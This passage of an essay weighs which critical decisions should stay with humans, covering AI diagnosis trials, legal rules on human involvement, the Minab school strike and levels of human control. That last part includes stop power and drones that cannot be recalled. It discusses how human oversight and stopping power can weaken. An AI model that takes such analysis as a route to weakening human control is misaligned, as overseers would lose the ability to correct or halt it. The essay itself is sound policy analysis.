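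Some of the comparisons are unfair to doctors. Those in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a difficult patient. The insulin trial is better evidence because it involved real patients and a result that matters to them. Insulin dosing is also unusually well suited to automation because regular blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for a year.

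The claim that doctors make AI worse needs separate evidence. Emanuel and his co-authors rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which found that combining humans with AI lowered performance on average where AI was better than humans. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, but according to Medical Economics, it found only that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which doesn't show that doctors made the results worse. Both results also describe only the arrangements that researchers happened to test. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree, for example, would often beat the AI alone if people's errors were independent enough. A hospital should compare the AI with the best arrangement it can afford before it concludes that involving doctors leads to more deaths.

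Medical Economics reports that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and that by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. A machine can therefore outperform every human for years and still benefit from a human partner, though in chess that benefit eventually disappeared.

Doctors' organisations object to the essay's conclusion. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians currently have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That may be true of many patients now, but their preference doesn't show which option would save more of them. Both sides also have something to gain. Whyte speaks for doctors, while two of the essay's co-authors have ties to AI companies,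 Neal Khosla as the head of Curai Health and Vinod Khosla as an investor in it and in OpenAI.

Ranji gives a more substantial reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, where he argues that doing well on individual tasks doesn't guarantee better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI advice improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health. But the trial tested AI that supported clinicians, so it isn't evidence against AI working alone.

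*Beyond autonomy* (2026) also argues that AI should be a doctor's teammate, because even the most sophisticated attempts at autonomy still show basic limitations. Some other obstacles are institutional. epocrates, a medical information service, notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules assume a human supervisor. Legislators could change these rules, so the rules explain why hospitals keep doctors in charge but don't show that hospitals should.

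If good trials established the first premise for some diagnosis, the arguments for reserving that diagnosis for humans would be weak. The hospital could answer for its choice of software, nobody would be condemning the patient, and a separate monitor could guard against faults. Patients who still wanted a human could have one after learning both error rates, because they would mainly be risking their own health. A court can't offer defendants the same choice, because they can't accept risks on behalf of future victims. The third premise is also much less plausible in court, because a human judge may give a defendant something he has a right to.

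### Where the lines are now

Governments have already reserved some decisions, or parts of them, but they have put the line in different places:

| Decision | What the rule requires of a human | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US use of nuclear weapons | To stay in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | US policy |
| US use of autonomous weapons | To exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Pentagon Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023 |
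| Court judgments in the EU | To make the final decision | Recital 61 of the AI Act, which isn't binding by itself |
| Automated decisions with serious effects in the EU | To take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | Article 22 of the GDPR, binding since May 2018 |
| Health insurers' refusals in California | To decide whether care is medically necessary | State law, binding since January 2025 |

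The US nuclear rule comes closest to reserving a decision entirely for humans, because it applies to informing the president as well as to the president's decision. China hasn't adopted the same rule, but in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance.

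Directive 3000.09 is much more flexible. Saxton, who still treated the 2023 version as current in July 2026, points out that it doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop". The right amount of human judgement depends on the target, the timing and the limits within which the weapon operates. The Pentagon can therefore permit a weapon like the Phalanx, where the human judgement comes before the firing. This flexibility is sensible for missile defence, but it means the directive doesn't reserve each decision to kill for a human. The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to an officer may fall largely outside it.

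Recital 61 of the EU AI Act allows AI to support judges but not to replace them. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but it doesn't create a duty. The Act's binding requirements for AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law take effect in December 2027. Even then, a judge could copy an AI's recommended judgment in two minutes and still formally have made the final decision.

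The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a similar weakness. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and where a law authorises the decision. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. European data protection authorities have published guidelines under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* goes too far when it says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. But outsiders can't easily check whether a reviewer uses that authority.

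The December 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores partly closes a loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank can no longer avoid the article just by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score. The test is now how much the score influences the decision, which a regulator can measure. In November 2025, the European Commission moved in the other direction, proposing that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

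California's law is the most precise of these rules. An insurer may use AI to help process requests for treatment, but the AI may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law doesn't require the same for approvals. It therefore requires human judgment where a mistake could deprive someone of care, and this takes little of doctors' time if the AI is good at recognising treatment that patients clearly need. The safeguard could still fail as it did at the welfare agency if one doctor had to approve hundreds of refusals a day.

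### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Palantir's Maven, which uses AI to help the US military identify targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Press reports that cite US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

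Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in this strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public doesn't know whether the software recommended the school, who approved the strike or what that person could see.

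Several of these statements could be true at once. Software can work as its developers intended and still pass on an old record that describes a school as a military building, and the officer who makes the final decision may have no way of knowing that the record is old. Neither Palantir's denial nor Amodei's point about the final decision would therefore establish that anyone had meaningful control. Officials who blame the AI may also have an interest in doing so, because it draws attention away from the people who maintained the records.

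Under the tracking condition, an investigator would ask whether the presence of children in the building would have changed the recommendation or the order. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, it probably would not have. But this would be a failure of the whole targeting process, and a team without AI could have made the same mistake from the same records. To blame the AI in particular, an investigator would need evidence that it selected the school, obscured the age of the information or led people to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

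The reported warnings matter most for the tracing condition. If they reached someone who understood them and could have stopped the strike, that person can answer for it, and there is no responsibility gap. If they reached only people without the authority to stop it, the military lacked an independent stop. If the commanders assumed that the software checked for schools while its developers assumed that officers did, nobody met the condition, as in the welfare agency case.

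The pace of the war doesn't settle whether AI caused the deaths at Minab either. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at the same time. With 20 teams, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, and some of the planning may have taken place weeks earlier. The question can't be settled until the Pentagon publishes how long the approving officer spent on this target, how old the imagery was and what happened to the warnings. Minab does show that little can be learned from the mere fact that a human made the final decision.

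### Four things a human can keep

Arguments about reserved decisions often treat control as something a person either has or lacks. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that it exists at different levels. People can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. For AI in critical decisions, a human can keep the single decision, the rule and threshold that the system applies, the choice to deploy it, and the power to stop it. The three arguments support keeping different things:

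| What a human keeps | Someone must answer | Judges who could be judged | Errors nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single decision | If people have a claim to reasons about their own case | Yes, for guilt and punishment | Only if one decision could cause irreversible mass harm |
| The rule and threshold | Yes | Partly, if those who set the rule also live under it | No |
| The choice to deploy | Yes | No | Yes, because it limits how far a fault can spread |
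| The power to stop | Yes, because answering includes putting things right | No | Yes |

The argument that human control leads to avoidable deaths applies mostly to decisions about individual cases, where people may replace a better answer with a worse one thousands of times. People can also cause deaths by refusing to deploy a good system or by stopping it needlessly, but they make these choices rarely and can base them on results from thousands of cases rather than an impression of one. Setting the threshold for an alarm is a different kind of decision, because making the system more accurate doesn't answer how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bleed.

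Handing over every individual decision could still weaken control at the other levels. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires a working loop in which someone or something senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. A hospital whose doctors haven't diagnosed a patient for ten years may have nobody who can tell whether the threshold is right or when to stop the system.

The hospital could therefore leave a small sample of cases to doctors. With the error rates from the earlier example, giving them 2% of the 100,000 patients would lead to about 40 additional errors, compared with 2,000 if they diagnosed everyone. Two patients would die as a result, which the hospital could avoid by having doctors record a diagnosis for each patient in the sample but basing treatment on the AI's answer.

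Keeping one kind of control can also mean giving up another. Saxton describes drones made by a company called Occam that hide in a defined area and attack whatever advances. Their developer compares them to a sophisticated minefield. A human sets the rules and chooses where to use them, but doesn't choose each target. An enemy can't jam the drones because they never receive a signal, which presumably means their own side can't order them to stop either. If so, nobody could call off an attack if a school bus entered the area or the war ended. A timer that switched the drones off after a few hours would limit the danger, but the commander would have to set it before she knew what would enter the area.
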